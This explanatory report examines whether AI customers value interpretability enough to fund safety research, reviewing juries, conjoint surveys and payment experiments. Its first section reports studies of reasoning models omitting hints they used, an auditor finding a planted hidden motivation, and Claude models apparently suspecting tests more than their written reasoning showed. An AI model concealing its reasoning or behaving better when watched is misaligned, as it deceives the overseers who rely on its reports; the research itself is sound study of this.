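# Do AI customers value interpretability or only correct answers, and can their demand fund safety research?

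## What are buyers choosing between, and how could their choice fund research?

Large language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, turn a user's words into numbers and run billions of calculations on them to produce new words. A model acquires its methods through training on a huge body of text rather than from engineers writing the calculations, and its developers cannot simply read those methods off afterwards. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand why a model produces its outputs, and the word also refers to research that aims to increase that understanding.

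One proposal is that customers will fund safety research, which is work to make AI systems behave as intended and to prevent serious harm, and which includes interpretability. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage in industries that especially value explained decisions. If that worked widely, safety research would have an income that did not depend on donors or governments. Whether it can work depends first on what the customers would be buying.

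### One loan, four things to buy

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had Claude Sonnet 4 act as a loan officer on 2,500 synthetic applications. They compared its decisions on pairs of applications that differed in one respect. In one pair, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation, and the model rejected one version and approved the other. It did not cite religion as a reason in either case. It treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the rejection, but in the approval it judged that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio.

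One flipped pair could be chance, but across all 2,500 applications the model approved the minority-religion versions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision flipped, its responses cited religion only 12.4% of the time. All seven models in the study had at least one influence of this kind on decisions about loans, hiring or university admissions. Some of the edits may have changed more than the researchers intended. They discarded 42% of the attributes they had planned to test because of this problem.

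The bank might want correct answers. Accuracy is the share of a model's answers that are correct, which for loans roughly means approving people who will repay and refusing those who will not. The bank learns whether borrowers repay only years later, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

The buyer might also want an explanation, which gives the user reasons for an output. For example, an applicant might receive a letter saying they were refused because their debts were too high for their income. The stated reason may or may not reflect how the model produced the decision.

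Visible reasoning is the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer, when the user can read it. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. It is longer and less polished than a letter to the applicant, and users do not always get the original. OpenAI gives users only a summary, according to its developer guide *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. Developers can read the full text from gpt-oss, OpenAI's downloadable models, but not from the models the company hosts, according to its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

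Finally, the bank might want evidence from the model's internal computations. The numbers computed between the input and the output are called activations, and mechanistic interpretability is research that uses such computations to explain a model's behaviour. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), who work at the Bank of England but wrote in their own names, applied this research to mortgages. They built 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was common among Black or White Americans, then gave them to Gemma 3, an open model from Google. The model treated the two groups alike, but the average difference between the groups' activations grew from layer to layer. When the researchers added an amplified copy of that difference to the middle layers, they could reverse nearly all the decisions they targeted.

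Tripathy and Buckmann multiplied the difference by factors of 5 to 40, so their experiment shows that the model carries a signal that can change decisions, but not that the signal changes any when a bank uses the model normally. A lender might still want to know about it, because the researchers also produced biased decisions by rewording the prompt and by tuning fewer than 6,000 of the model's parameters. Checking approval rates alone would not have revealed either weakness in advance.

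### Why a plausible reason can be false

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what caused the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to a person. The paragraphs about the debt-to-income ratio were plausible, but they left out something that affected the decision, and a reader has no way to notice the omission. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could tell by reading whether an explanation matched the model's process would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

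A model can give a false explanation of its reasoning without intending to deceive. When a user asks Claude how it added 36 and 59, it describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined Claude's activations and found that it instead used two parallel routes, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out the last digit. The paper suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but learned to do arithmetic separately. Claude therefore gives the right answer, 95, with a plausible but false explanation of how it got there.

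An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that supposedly highlights the words a model relied on. It actually highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. People would trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions with the tool than without it, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. A customer could sensibly pay for this tool to help spot errors, but it would give them no understanding of the model.

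In 2025 Anthropic tested the faithfulness of models' visible reasoning by adding hints about the answer to quiz questions, confirming that the models used the hints, and counting how often the reasoning mentioned them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 39% of the time. The quizzes were artificial and easy enough that the models did not need to reason in writing. Harder tasks might force models to write out more of their actual reasoning.

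Newer models still have this weakness in settings closer to office work. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models material that revealed a user's leanings, such as political ones, and checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to those leanings. Every model recorded such a decision less often when the material came through a software tool, such as an email search, than when it was in the user's message. Every model also did so less often when it had to infer the leanings than when a summary stated them. An AI system that retrieves and reads an applicant's file would get much of its information through tools and by inference.

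Visible reasoning can still be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation will be perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, so they prefer to ask whether one is faithful enough for a given job. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length give more faithful explanations than other models, though still not entirely faithful ones.

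Evidence from inside a model needs the same scrutiny. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a tool that translates a model's activations into English sentences. The company warns that these sentences sometimes contain invented details. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that an explanation has little value unless an independent check could refute it, and points to earlier methods that gave the same output even after researchers scrambled the model's weights.

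Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built many such checks in *Would this change your answer?* In one case, a Gemma model misdescribed what a short piece of code did in 26 of 30 attempts. When the team renamed two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error only once in 30 attempts, so the names had been misleading it. An investigation like this costs a dollar or two and needs no access to activations. The team also tested whether three tools that read activations, including Anthropic's translator, helped another AI system predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. With any of these tools, the system predicted no better than it did from the conversation alone. On that evidence, a bank that wants to know why a model refused a loan should rerun the application with changes before it pays anyone to examine the model's activations.

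Looking inside a model may be worth more to someone who wants to alter it. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that written instructions against bias failed in hiring tasks once the prompts included realistic company details. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups. When they found the patterns for race and gender in the model's activations and neutralised them, the gap fell to under 1% in most cases and never exceeded 2.5%. They did this on open models. A customer who can only use a model over the internet would depend on the seller to make the edit.

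### Who the buyers are

AI customers have very different reasons to care about interpretability. Consumers pay a subscription or nothing, and mostly judge an answer by whether it worked. Developers who build software on someone else's model can use visible reasoning to find out why their product goes wrong. An ordinary company buying AI for its staff may want some record of why a system acted as it did, among its other requirements for a supplier.

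Regulated firms can have a demand for interpretability that comes from some other requirement, which economists call derived demand. Amodei gives the example of mortgage assessment, where the law requires decisions to be explainable, so an opaque model may be unusable however accurate it is. Such a lender needs an explanation that satisfies the law, but the explanation needs to match how the model actually made the decision only if somebody checks.

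Scientists may want an explanation above all, since a model can predict a protein's structure very well without helping a biologist understand why the protein has that structure. AI laboratories also use their own interpretability research. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and Anthropic used its activation translator to find the training data responsible. Customers got a better product from this work, though none of them had ordered it.

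The bank chooses and pays for the model, but some of the harm from a wrong refusal falls on the loan applicant. That harm is an externality because the applicant is not a party to the sale.

### The market case as a chain

The argument that customers will fund safety research has five links, and it needs all of them:

1. Buyers prefer AI that they can inspect.
2. The preference changes what they buy or how much they pay.
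3. Sellers earn more by supplying inspectable AI.
4. The extra revenue funds research.
5. That research reduces serious risks.

Surveys can test the first link by measuring stated preference, which is what people say they want in a questionnaire or a hypothetical choice. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, told participants that an AI is explainable if its decisions "can be explained in non-technical terms", then asked how important this was in various uses, "even if it performs accurately". Participants could choose the top of the scale without giving up any money, time or correct answers. The question also drew attention to a feature that many people would never think about while picking an app, and some participants presumably gave the answer that sounded responsible.

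To know whether a preference for interpretability leads to purchases, we need evidence of revealed preference, which is what people want as shown by their actual choices and payments. The usual measure is willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to get something. Nussberger and colleagues had a good reason for not using it, because the debate about interpretable AI began before there were many products that differed in interpretability for people to choose between. Real purchases are also hard to interpret, because a customer who switches models gets a different price, speed and level of accuracy all at once, and an employee often uses whatever the employer bought. The cleanest evidence would come from experiments in which people spend real money, or accept real mistakes, to get an explanation alongside otherwise identical answers.

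Even then, buyers cannot see whether an explanation is faithful, so they pay for the one that convinces them. A convincing explanation will usually be cheaper to produce than a faithful one, so a healthy market in explanations could grow while relying on hardly any interpretability research.

Sellers profit from interpretability if it brings in more than it costs, through higher prices, customers who stay longer, or contracts won from rivals that lack it. Anthropic says its translator is too expensive to run over every word of a long transcript, because it writes hundreds of tokens (word fragments) for every activation it reads. Customer demand funds research if firms spend more on interpretability as it helps bring in sales, and would not have spent that money anyway. Extra revenue can just as easily go into chips and larger models. Even money spent on interpretability may not go to safety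 research. For example, a bank's need for letters explaining loan refusals does not obviously pay for work on detecting deception.

Whether interpretability research lowers risk has nothing to do with customers, and people in the field also doubt that it does. Christopher Potts, who counts interpretability among his favourite research areas, wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that it had not come close to making AI safer. His example was OpenAI's GPT-4o becoming extremely flattering towards users. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, analysis of the model's internals played no part.

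Newer evidence points the other way. Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motivation, and an automated auditor found it 12 to 15% of the time with the activation translator, against less than 3% with other tools. But that motivation was planted, and Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit from the same kind of tool on behaviour that nobody had planted. Perhaps more telling, in Anthropic's own safety tests the translated activations suggested that Claude models suspected they were being tested more often than their written reasoning showed. Signs of this suspicion appeared on 26% of the problems in a standard coding test and in under 1% of ordinary conversations. A model that can recognise a test may behave better during it than afterwards, and a tester who reads only the model's words could miss that.

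## What do people say they want when explanation and accuracy conflict?

A person can say explanations are very important and still refuse to accept a single extra mistake to get one. The market case starts from the premise that customers value interpretability. Surveys therefore test that premise better when they make people choose between a system they can understand and one that is right more often.

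When researchers make people choose between explanation and accuracy, the answers depend heavily on what the AI is deciding. People lean further towards accuracy in medicine than in hiring, lending or criminal justice. Answers also depend on who is asked, and some professionals choose a model they can question even when it is less accurate.

### Two juries, four decisions

In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) studied two citizens' juries in England. A citizens' jury is a group of ordinary people who hear expert evidence for several days, discuss it, and answer a policy question. These juries had to decide whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that made the decisions less accurate.

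The organisers chose 36 jurors, 18 in Manchester and 18 in Coventry, from 451 applicants. They roughly matched the jurors to the English population on characteristics such as age and education, and on how comfortable they were with automated decisions. Each juror received £500 for five days. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces UK data protection law, helped fund the work and later used it in guidance on explaining AI decisions.

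The jurors compared three imaginary systems:

- System A followed rules that a person could trace from start to finish, but it was less accurate than a human expert.
- System B matched a human expert. People could find out which facts mattered to its decisions, but not how they mattered.
- System C used deep learning, the family of methods behind today's language models. It was more accurate than a human expert and gave no explanation.

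After discussing each use, the jurors voted in private on which system an organisation should choose.

| Decision | A: full explanation, least accurate | B: partial explanation | C: no explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching a donated kidney to a patient | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The kidney votes show that importance ratings can mislead. Thirteen jurors said it was fairly or very important for a patient to receive an explanation, but only three jurors voted for a system that offered any, so at least ten of those thirteen chose to go without. In the criminal justice case, 26 jurors called an explanation at least fairly important, but at least 11 of them accepted less than a full one.

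The jurors' reasons often concerned what someone could do with the explanation. A rejected job applicant could use it to improve the next application. An offender could learn what to work on in rehabilitation. A patient who gets a kidney has less use for an explanation. As a group in Coventry put it, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". For stroke diagnosis, jurors pointed out that doctors don't normally explain how they reached their conclusion.

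Jurors also trusted the idea of accuracy more in some settings than in others. In recruitment, they doubted that there was one best person for the job, so they thought a system could not be right about a candidate in the way it could about a stroke. In criminal justice, some doubted that software could judge a person's potential to reoffend at all. They worried that past decisions had biased the data, and thought an explanation would help people find and challenge that bias. Other jurors saw the bias of human decision-makers as a reason to use AI.

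The sample was small, at 36 people, and the recruitment result differed between the cities. Manchester's jurors split evenly across the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose system B. The witnesses also differed between uses. For the medical decisions, the jurors heard from a kidney patient waiting for a donor and a support worker from a stroke charity. For the other two, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be judged by them. Hearing from a rejected applicant or a former prisoner might have changed the votes, though it is hard to guess by how much.

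### When the participant plays the buyer

The jurors were deciding what would be good policy, which is a different task from choosing software for a company. In 2025, Hunsicker, König and Langer asked 468 people to imagine making that choice (*Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*). Each participant selected a system for one of four uses: diagnosing an eye disease, screening job applicants, scoring borrowers, or choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme.

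The most transparent system was right 75% of the time, the middle one 85%, and the opaque one 95%. The choice was stark, since moving from the most transparent system to the opaque one cut mistakes from 25 in every 100 cases to 5.

Even so, many people did not choose the most accurate system. On a scale from 1 (most transparent) to 3 (most accurate), the average choice was 1.99, near the midpoint. The odds of choosing a more accurate system were 1.88 times as high for the eye disease as for hiring or lending, and 1.67 times as high as for criminal justice. Under the fitted model, about 43% of people would pick the most accurate but opaque system for the eye disease, and about 29% would for hiring or lending.

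These results point in the same direction as the juries' results, but the preference for accuracy in medicine is much weaker. Several things could explain the gap. Strokes kill people quickly, while the eye disease does not. The jurors' opaque system also beat human experts, which may be more persuasive than an accuracy percentage. The jurors had five days to consider the question, while the online participants spent about seven minutes on the whole questionnaire.

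The team also tested framing, the effect of describing the same facts in different words. Shoppers, for example, tend to rate meat more highly when it is labeled 75% lean than when it is labeled 25% fat. Half of the participants read that a system was right in 95% of cases, and half read that it was wrong in 5%. The researchers expected the second group to dwell on mistakes and therefore choose the more accurate system.

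The wording did not clearly change what people chose. The odds of choosing a more accurate system were 19% lower among people who read about accuracy than among people who read about errors. This difference was in the predicted direction, but the uncertainty range ran from 42% lower to 14% higher, so the true effect could be zero.

The wording did change what people thought of the system they had picked. Those who read about accuracy rated it 0.17 points more competent on a five-point scale and trusted it 0.18 points more. These effects are small, but a seller can get them just by changing the wording. If buyers' trust depends partly on how a product is described, companies can meet some of the demand for trustworthy AI through marketing.

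Another result should worry anyone who hopes that buyers will reward real interpretability. People who chose a more transparent system felt they could understand it better, by about three quarters of a point for each step towards transparency. But they based this feeling on a description that called the system transparent, as nobody had used the systems or seen an explanation from one. The choice did not necessarily cause the feeling, since some people may have chosen the system because it sounded understandable.

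People who like to explore how technology works leaned towards transparency, while people who generally trust automated systems leaned towards accuracy. Hunsicker and colleagues measured these traits after participants chose, so choosing may have influenced their answers. If the pattern is real, software developers may want to inspect a model more than the average customer does.

Together, the experimental conditions explained only about 4% of the variation in what people chose. Choices differed on average between medicine and hiring, but knowing the use does little to predict what a particular person will pick. The participants were also members of the public playing a role, without the advisers, budget and boss that a real purchasing manager has.

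### Patients, doctors and accountants

People often choose AI systems that make decisions about someone else, and the chooser and the person affected may want different things. In a 2026 conference paper, *AI-Support-Systems in Health Care Decisions*, Krügel, Uhl and Bodenschatz asked people to judge medical AI as a patient, the doctor, or a neutral observer. Those who imagined being the patient favoured accuracy over explanation more strongly than the other participants did.

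Doctors may want explanations more than patients do because they may have to defend a decision to colleagues or answer for it when it goes wrong. In a survey by Diprose and colleagues, cited by Van der Veer and colleagues, 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI. The survey did not ask them to give up any accuracy, so it may overstate how far they differ from patients. But hospitals buy medical AI and patients generally don't, so the market could supply more explanation than patients would choose for themselves.

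The best evidence that some professionals will give up accuracy for explainability comes from cost experts at a German carmaker, who estimate what a new product will cost to make while engineers are still designing it. In *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models*, Hammann and Wouters (2025) gave these experts several versions of a task that mirrored their work and a choice of three kinds of model.

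The experts mostly preferred two simpler models to the most accurate one, which they chose in only a few situations. The most accurate model was gradient boosted regression, which adds together many small decision rules and is hard for a person to follow. The simpler models were multiple linear regression, a formula that gives each feature of the product a weight, and case-based reasoning, which estimates the cost from similar past products.

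In this job, a more accurate estimate is less useful if nobody can question it, because engineers and managers will ask why the figure is so high, what happens if they change a part, and why it differs from the last model's. The expert has to answer them, and often knows something about the new design that is missing from the data.

Explanation mattered more to the experts when the project was unpredictable, when development was at an early stage, when they were costing a complete product, and when the estimate was far from the target. They had more reason to doubt the estimate in these situations, which suggests that people want explanations partly to check accuracy. This exposes a weakness in the other studies, which told jurors and online participants exactly how accurate each system was and gave them no reason to disbelieve it. A real buyer has to find out how accurate a system is. A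 bank that waits years to learn whether its borrowers repay might value an explanation much more than someone who has just read that the system is right 95% of the time.

The carmaker's staff were still choosing within a study, and they are a narrow group. Hammann and Wouters also got different results when they measured the importance of explanation directly and indirectly, and they advise caution with the indirect method.

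### Why surveys rank explanation so differently

Some surveys vary several features of a system at once instead of setting explanation against accuracy. Kühne and Jacobsen, in *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care*, analysed the answers of 3,030 people in Germany who read short descriptions of AI in a hospital. The descriptions varied at random in how often the AI made mistakes compared with doctors, how far doctors could trace its decisions, how it affected costs, and whether it decided alone. There were 54 combinations, and each person judged one for diagnosis and one for treatment.

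Reliability had the most influence, accounting for up to 10.5% of the differences in people's answers. Transparency accounted for up to 4%, costs for up to 1.5%, and the AI's independence for up to 1.3%. Transparency therefore mattered more than costs, even though the costs presented ranged from halving to doubling over ten years. This doesn't show willingness to pay for transparency, because the respondents were not paying the hospital's bill.

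The German descriptions also tied transparency to supervision, so the least transparent AI was one whose decisions doctors could not trace and that nobody monitored. Someone who objected to it may have wanted a person to monitor it and cared little about how it reached its decisions. A hospital could provide that by checking the results regularly, without any interpretability research.

An earlier Danish survey produced a different order. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021), about 1,000 people chose between imaginary hospitals whose AI systems differed in six ways, including accuracy. According to Kühne and Jacobsen, the most important feature was that a physician kept final responsibility, followed by explainability and then testing for discrimination.

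These rankings don't have to contradict each other, because a feature's importance in such a survey depends on how widely the researchers vary it. Accuracy can have little effect on people's choices if every hospital's AI is at least as good as a doctor, but a large effect if some systems make more mistakes than a doctor. Two competing companies could therefore commission honest surveys and find explanation ranked near the top in one and near the bottom in the other.

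### Do explanation and accuracy have to conflict?

All of these choices assume that a buyer must give up some accuracy to get interpretability, or the reverse. *Shaking up the dogma* (Grote and Buchholz, 2025) describes the general idea that anyone choosing a machine learning model has to balance accurate predictions against workings that people can interpret. Some researchers think the two conflict much less often than this implies.

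They first argue that a simple model is sometimes just as accurate. A loan application contains a limited number of well-defined facts, such as income and existing debts. If a short formula predicts repayment as well as a large neural network, the bank loses no accuracy by using the formula. Van der Veer and colleagues accept that this happens in healthcare too, and suggest that developers could show users the results of a simple model next to those of a complex one.

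A second argument is that accuracy should be judged by the combined mistakes of the person and the model. A doctor who can follow a model's logic may notice that it has overlooked something, rather than having to accept or ignore its answer. The Next Web (2020) quotes a researcher who says that in some cases "more interpretability leads to better overall accuracy, not worse". On this view, a model that scores slightly lower on a test can lead to better decisions in a clinic. This benefit depends on the doctor catching the model's errors, and a doctor can also overrule a model that was right.

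People also don't always understand simple models. A loan officer can inspect a formula with forty weights, but may be no better at predicting its decisions than a neural network's. Extra information about a model can confuse people. If users don't understand the simple model, the buyer may give up accuracy and get nothing in return.

Explanation and accuracy can still conflict when the task is harder. Hammann and Wouters note that with large data sets and complex problems, even experts often struggle to interpret the most accurate models. Researchers have built tools that explain such models afterwards, but Hunsicker and colleagues point out that these explanations need checking and may not hold beyond the cases examined. So a lender scoring applications from a table of figures may not face a trade-off, while a hospital reading scans may face a serious one.

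The choice is different again for language models. No short formula can draft a contract or answer a customer's email, so a company cannot buy the equivalent of the jurors' System A for this work. It has to choose between models that are all largely opaque. An explanation is an addition to the answer, and the customer usually gives up money, time or attention to get it, rather than correct answers. The surveys measure how much accuracy people would give up for a full explanation, but nobody sells a language model that offers one at any level of accuracy. Experiments that put a price on explanations are closer to the decision these customers face.

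*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates that judged accuracy has the largest effect on which chatbot answer people choose. But users vary widely. About 16% give accuracy no weight, while a user three quarters of the way up the range gives it 1.6 times the average weight.

Users care a lot about avoiding a bad answer and much less about the difference between a good answer and a slightly better one. As models improve, accuracy may therefore decide fewer of their choices between answers, and other features may matter more. When accuracy is equal, users differ most in their taste for links, emoji and tables. A link can help a user check a claim, but it doesn't show how the model works.

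---

This note is for the editor and isn't part of the section. I left out the study-by-study account of Nussberger and colleagues. The researcher reports that the tool marked the journal's page "not to be used", with an instruction not to look for it elsewhere, and asks you to decide whether this copy may be used. I haven't seen a decision. Section 1 already draws on the same paper. If you approve it, the account should go before the part on the juries.

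## Do people pay for explanations when it costs them something?

A language model's explanation is an addition to its answer, so whether customers can fund interpretability depends partly on what they will give up for an explanation.

Most of the evidence suggests that people will give up little for explanations. Germans who compared hypothetical AI assistants valued explanations, but small costs were enough to outweigh that preference. When people made decisions on real loans with help from an AI, more than half did not look at an explanation that was available on request. The main exception is an online game in which players paid about three quarters more, or an extra one and a half US cents, for advice that came with an explanation.

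### How choices reveal a price

Few people could say offhand how much money an AI's explanations are worth to them, but researchers can estimate it with choice-based conjoint analysis. They show people several imaginary products, ask them to choose one, then change the features and ask again. As *Physicians' preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools* explains in introducing its survey of German radiologists, including price as a feature lets researchers estimate what each of the other features is worth.

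Suppose people in a survey choose between AI assistants that differ only in monthly price and whether they explain their recommendations. The researchers assume that each feature adds to or subtracts from an assistant's appeal, and estimate the amounts that best predict people's choices. If explanations add 0.6 and each extra euro subtracts 0.2, explanations are worth 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = €3 a month, because a €3 price rise would exactly cancel their appeal.

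We can use the same numbers to estimate how many people would buy. In the most common model, if one assistant's appeal exceeds another's by *d*, the share of people who choose it is 1 / (1 + e^−*d*), where e is about 2.718. At equal prices, 65% of people would choose the assistant that explains itself. If it cost €5 more, its appeal would be 0.4 lower than the other's and 40% would still choose it, so the seller would lose more than a third of its customers.

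*Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021) reports a conjoint study that varied the format, length and level of detail of explanations for targeted adverts and loan decisions. The study left out price, so it can show which explanations people like but not whether they would pay for them. Counterfactual explanations describe what would have changed a decision, and researchers often favour them. Most people didn't like this kind of explanation unless they had received an unfavourable decision, such as a refused loan. They also preferred explanations that gave specific facts for loans and general categories for adverts.

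These preferences are about how an explanation reads. Ramon and colleagues note that the format need not be linked to the algorithm that made the decision. A lender could therefore give applicants the kind of letter they prefer while keeping the same opaque model.

### Explanations against a monthly bill

*Consumers Are Willing to Pay a Price for Explainable, But Not for Green AI* (König, Wurster and Siewert, 2022) is the best-known conjoint study of explainable AI that considered cost. More than 1,000 people in Germany chose between personal AI assistants. They hardly cared how much energy an assistant used. They valued explanations, but minor costs offset that value. The Technical University of Munich, where the research took place, concluded that consumer demand was unlikely to bring about explainable AI and that regulation was needed.

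The respondents weren't spending their own money, which probably makes the German result worse for the market case. People tend to say they would pay more when the price is hypothetical, yet even a hypothetical price put these respondents off. But they were judging a description, and someone who had used an assistant for a month might have found its explanations more helpful than expected.

Osaka University's *AI assistants offer challenging choice* (2024) reports a conjoint survey of 833 Japanese adults in which transparency affected the choice of assistant more than performance did. This can be reconciled with the German result because "performance" meant how satisfied users were, so nobody knowingly accepted more wrong answers in exchange for an explanation. Respondents could also care more about transparency than user satisfaction without being willing to pay much for it. High prices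 put them off too, and the lead researcher, Tomohiro Ioku, described transparency as a secondary concern for many consumers.

*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, a review of 27 choice experiments on medical AI, offers a rough comparison in dollars. Ten of the experiments estimated what people would give up in money or time. In those that used a monthly fee or a price per visit, people would pay between 8 and 26 cents for each 1% improvement in diagnostic accuracy. They placed the least value, between 2 cents and $2, on the format of a system's results and on features related to ethical concerns.

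At those rates, a 10% improvement in accuracy would be worth between 80 cents and $2.60, so the gap between the most and least valued features is smaller than it first appears. Neither of the low-value categories is the same as explanation. Still, the amounts are small, even though the payments were hypothetical and for decisions about people's health, where we might expect them to spend freely.

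### How to get an honest bid

When real money is involved, people also have a reason to understate what they would pay. In an ordinary negotiation, someone willing to pay up to £4 might offer £2. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, published in 1964, removes that reason by making the price independent of the bid. The participant bids the most they would pay, and the researcher then draws a price at random. The participant buys at that price if it is no higher than their bid, and otherwise there is no sale.

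Suppose someone values a subscription at £4. If they bid £6 and the price turns out to be £5, they have to pay £5 for something worth £4 to them. If they bid £2 and the price is £3, they miss a bargain. A bid of £4 avoids both mistakes.

For example, suppose every price from £0 to £10 is equally likely. The participant buys at any price *p* up to their bid *b* and gains 4 − *p* pounds. Averaged over all prices, the gain is (4*b* − *b*²/2) / 10 pounds, which is 80p for a bid of £4 but only 60p for a bid of £2 or £6.

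People need help to see that an honest bid is best. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants bid for weekly subscriptions to AI assistants, priced at what it cost the researchers to provide them. The researchers explained why honesty was the best strategy, then checked that participants could work out what two fictional bidders would pay. Bids also have to lead to real purchases. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), a study of how people value AI-written text, gave participants a $15 allowance to bid for access to the model whose writing they preferred, but warns readers to treat the bids as hypothetical or only weakly tied to money.

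### The lemonade stand

Ben David, Resheff and Tron used a game to study payment in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021). All three had worked at Intuit, which sells financial software. They recruited 449 people online in the United States, who each ran an imaginary lemonade stand for two weeks of game time. Players first earned 20 coins, worth 2 cents each, by doing simple sums. Each game day, they saw a weather forecast and the price of lemons, then decided how many cups to make.

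From the third day, an adviser suggested a number of cups. Some players read that the adviser was a human expert, and others read that it was an algorithm. Some of those with an algorithm received only the number, and others also received a short explanation. The advice was equally good for everyone.

The algorithm's advice was perfect at first, but on day seven it recommended that everyone make ten cups, the maximum, and no customers came. The next day, use of the advice fell by 41% among players who had received no explanation, 21% among those who had read how certain the algorithm was, and 16% among those who had read which facts it used. Explanations may therefore help a company keep its customers after a visible mistake, which could be worth more to it than a higher price.

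On the last day, the researchers asked players what they would pay for the advice, which had been free until then. Players with an unexplained algorithm offered 1.005 coins on average, while those with one of the three explanations offered 1.774. The table shows how strong the evidence is for each explanation. Its last column gives the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the explanation had no real effect. Researchers usually look for a figure below 5%.

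| Type of explanation | What the player read | Probability if there were no real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Global | The advice uses several years of data from lemonade stands | 1.5% |
| Feature-based | The same, plus the player's own past sales and market demand | 5.7% |
| Performance-based | The same data as the global explanation, plus the algorithm's 90% certainty | 0.6% |

The global and performance-based explanations clearly raised payments, while the effect of the feature-based explanation narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Payments did not differ significantly among the three types, so this experiment provides no evidence that people pay more for a more detailed explanation.

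The extra payment for explained advice was only one and a half cents, but that was nearly a third of what a player could make on an average day in the game by matching demand perfectly. By the game's rules, customers wanted about five cups on an average day and each cup sold made a profit of about half a coin, so such a player would make about 2.5 coins. Even so, it would be rash to expect people to pay 77% more for a $20 subscription because it came with explanations.

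The players also named their own price, without the random draw that makes an honest bid the best one, so they had a reason to offer less than the advice was worth to them. This was true of every group, so the difference between the groups is more reliable than the amounts. Once the advice cost money, players who got explanations were not significantly more or less likely to keep using it than players who got the unexplained algorithm.

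It is less clear what the players were paying for. The researchers set the early advice to match upcoming demand and planned the failure on day seven. No algorithm had calculated the advice from years of lemonade sales. The players paid extra for a sentence that sounded informative but did not describe where the advice came from. A seller could charge that premium without doing any interpretability research.

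The performance-based explanation had the largest estimated effect on payment, though the differences between explanations could be due to chance. It was the same as the global explanation except for an added claim about how often the algorithm was right. Some of the players' apparent demand for explanation may therefore have been demand for reassurance about accuracy.

### When people would rather not know

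Unlike the lemonade players, a lender might have reason to fear an explanation if it showed that the lender's AI treated some applicants unfairly. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026), an economist at Harvard Business School, tested how people behave in that position. He worked with a private US lender and had online participants act as its loan officers. Their answers could determine who received real loans of $10,000.

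Each participant considered two unemployed borrowers, one of whom an AI had rated low risk and the other high risk. They could follow the AI and approve only the low-risk borrower, or override it and approve both. Some participants received a fixed 50-cent bonus. The others could earn a $1 bonus that depended on repayment, which gave them the same incentive as the lender.

About 80% of participants looked at the AI's prediction when they had the choice, but only about 45% looked at the explanation, according to *Explanations on Mute*, a Harvard Business School AI Institute article about the December 2025 version of the paper. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to look at the prediction, but also more likely to avoid the explanation. The difference in avoidance was 8.8 percentage points according to *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary by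 the research library Altiorem, and about 10 points in a version of the task that drew attention to fairness, according to the Harvard article.

Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance, which means avoiding information that would make a convenient choice harder to justify. Some explanations showed that the AI had rated a borrower high-risk partly because of their race or gender. Participants who saw this were 7.4 points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally, even though following the AI's recommendation was more profitable. Someone who hadn't looked could take the higher expected bonus and tell themselves that they had only followed a risk score.

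These participants might simply have disliked reading explanations, so Chan ran a version without the moral problem. His preregistered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), describes borrowers who differed in whether their phone numbers were odd or even, with no mention of race or gender. In this version, the difference between the two bonus groups almost disappeared. It also shrank when Chan presented the explanations as purely financial. These results are good evidence that the repayment group was avoiding what the explanation might reveal about discrimination.

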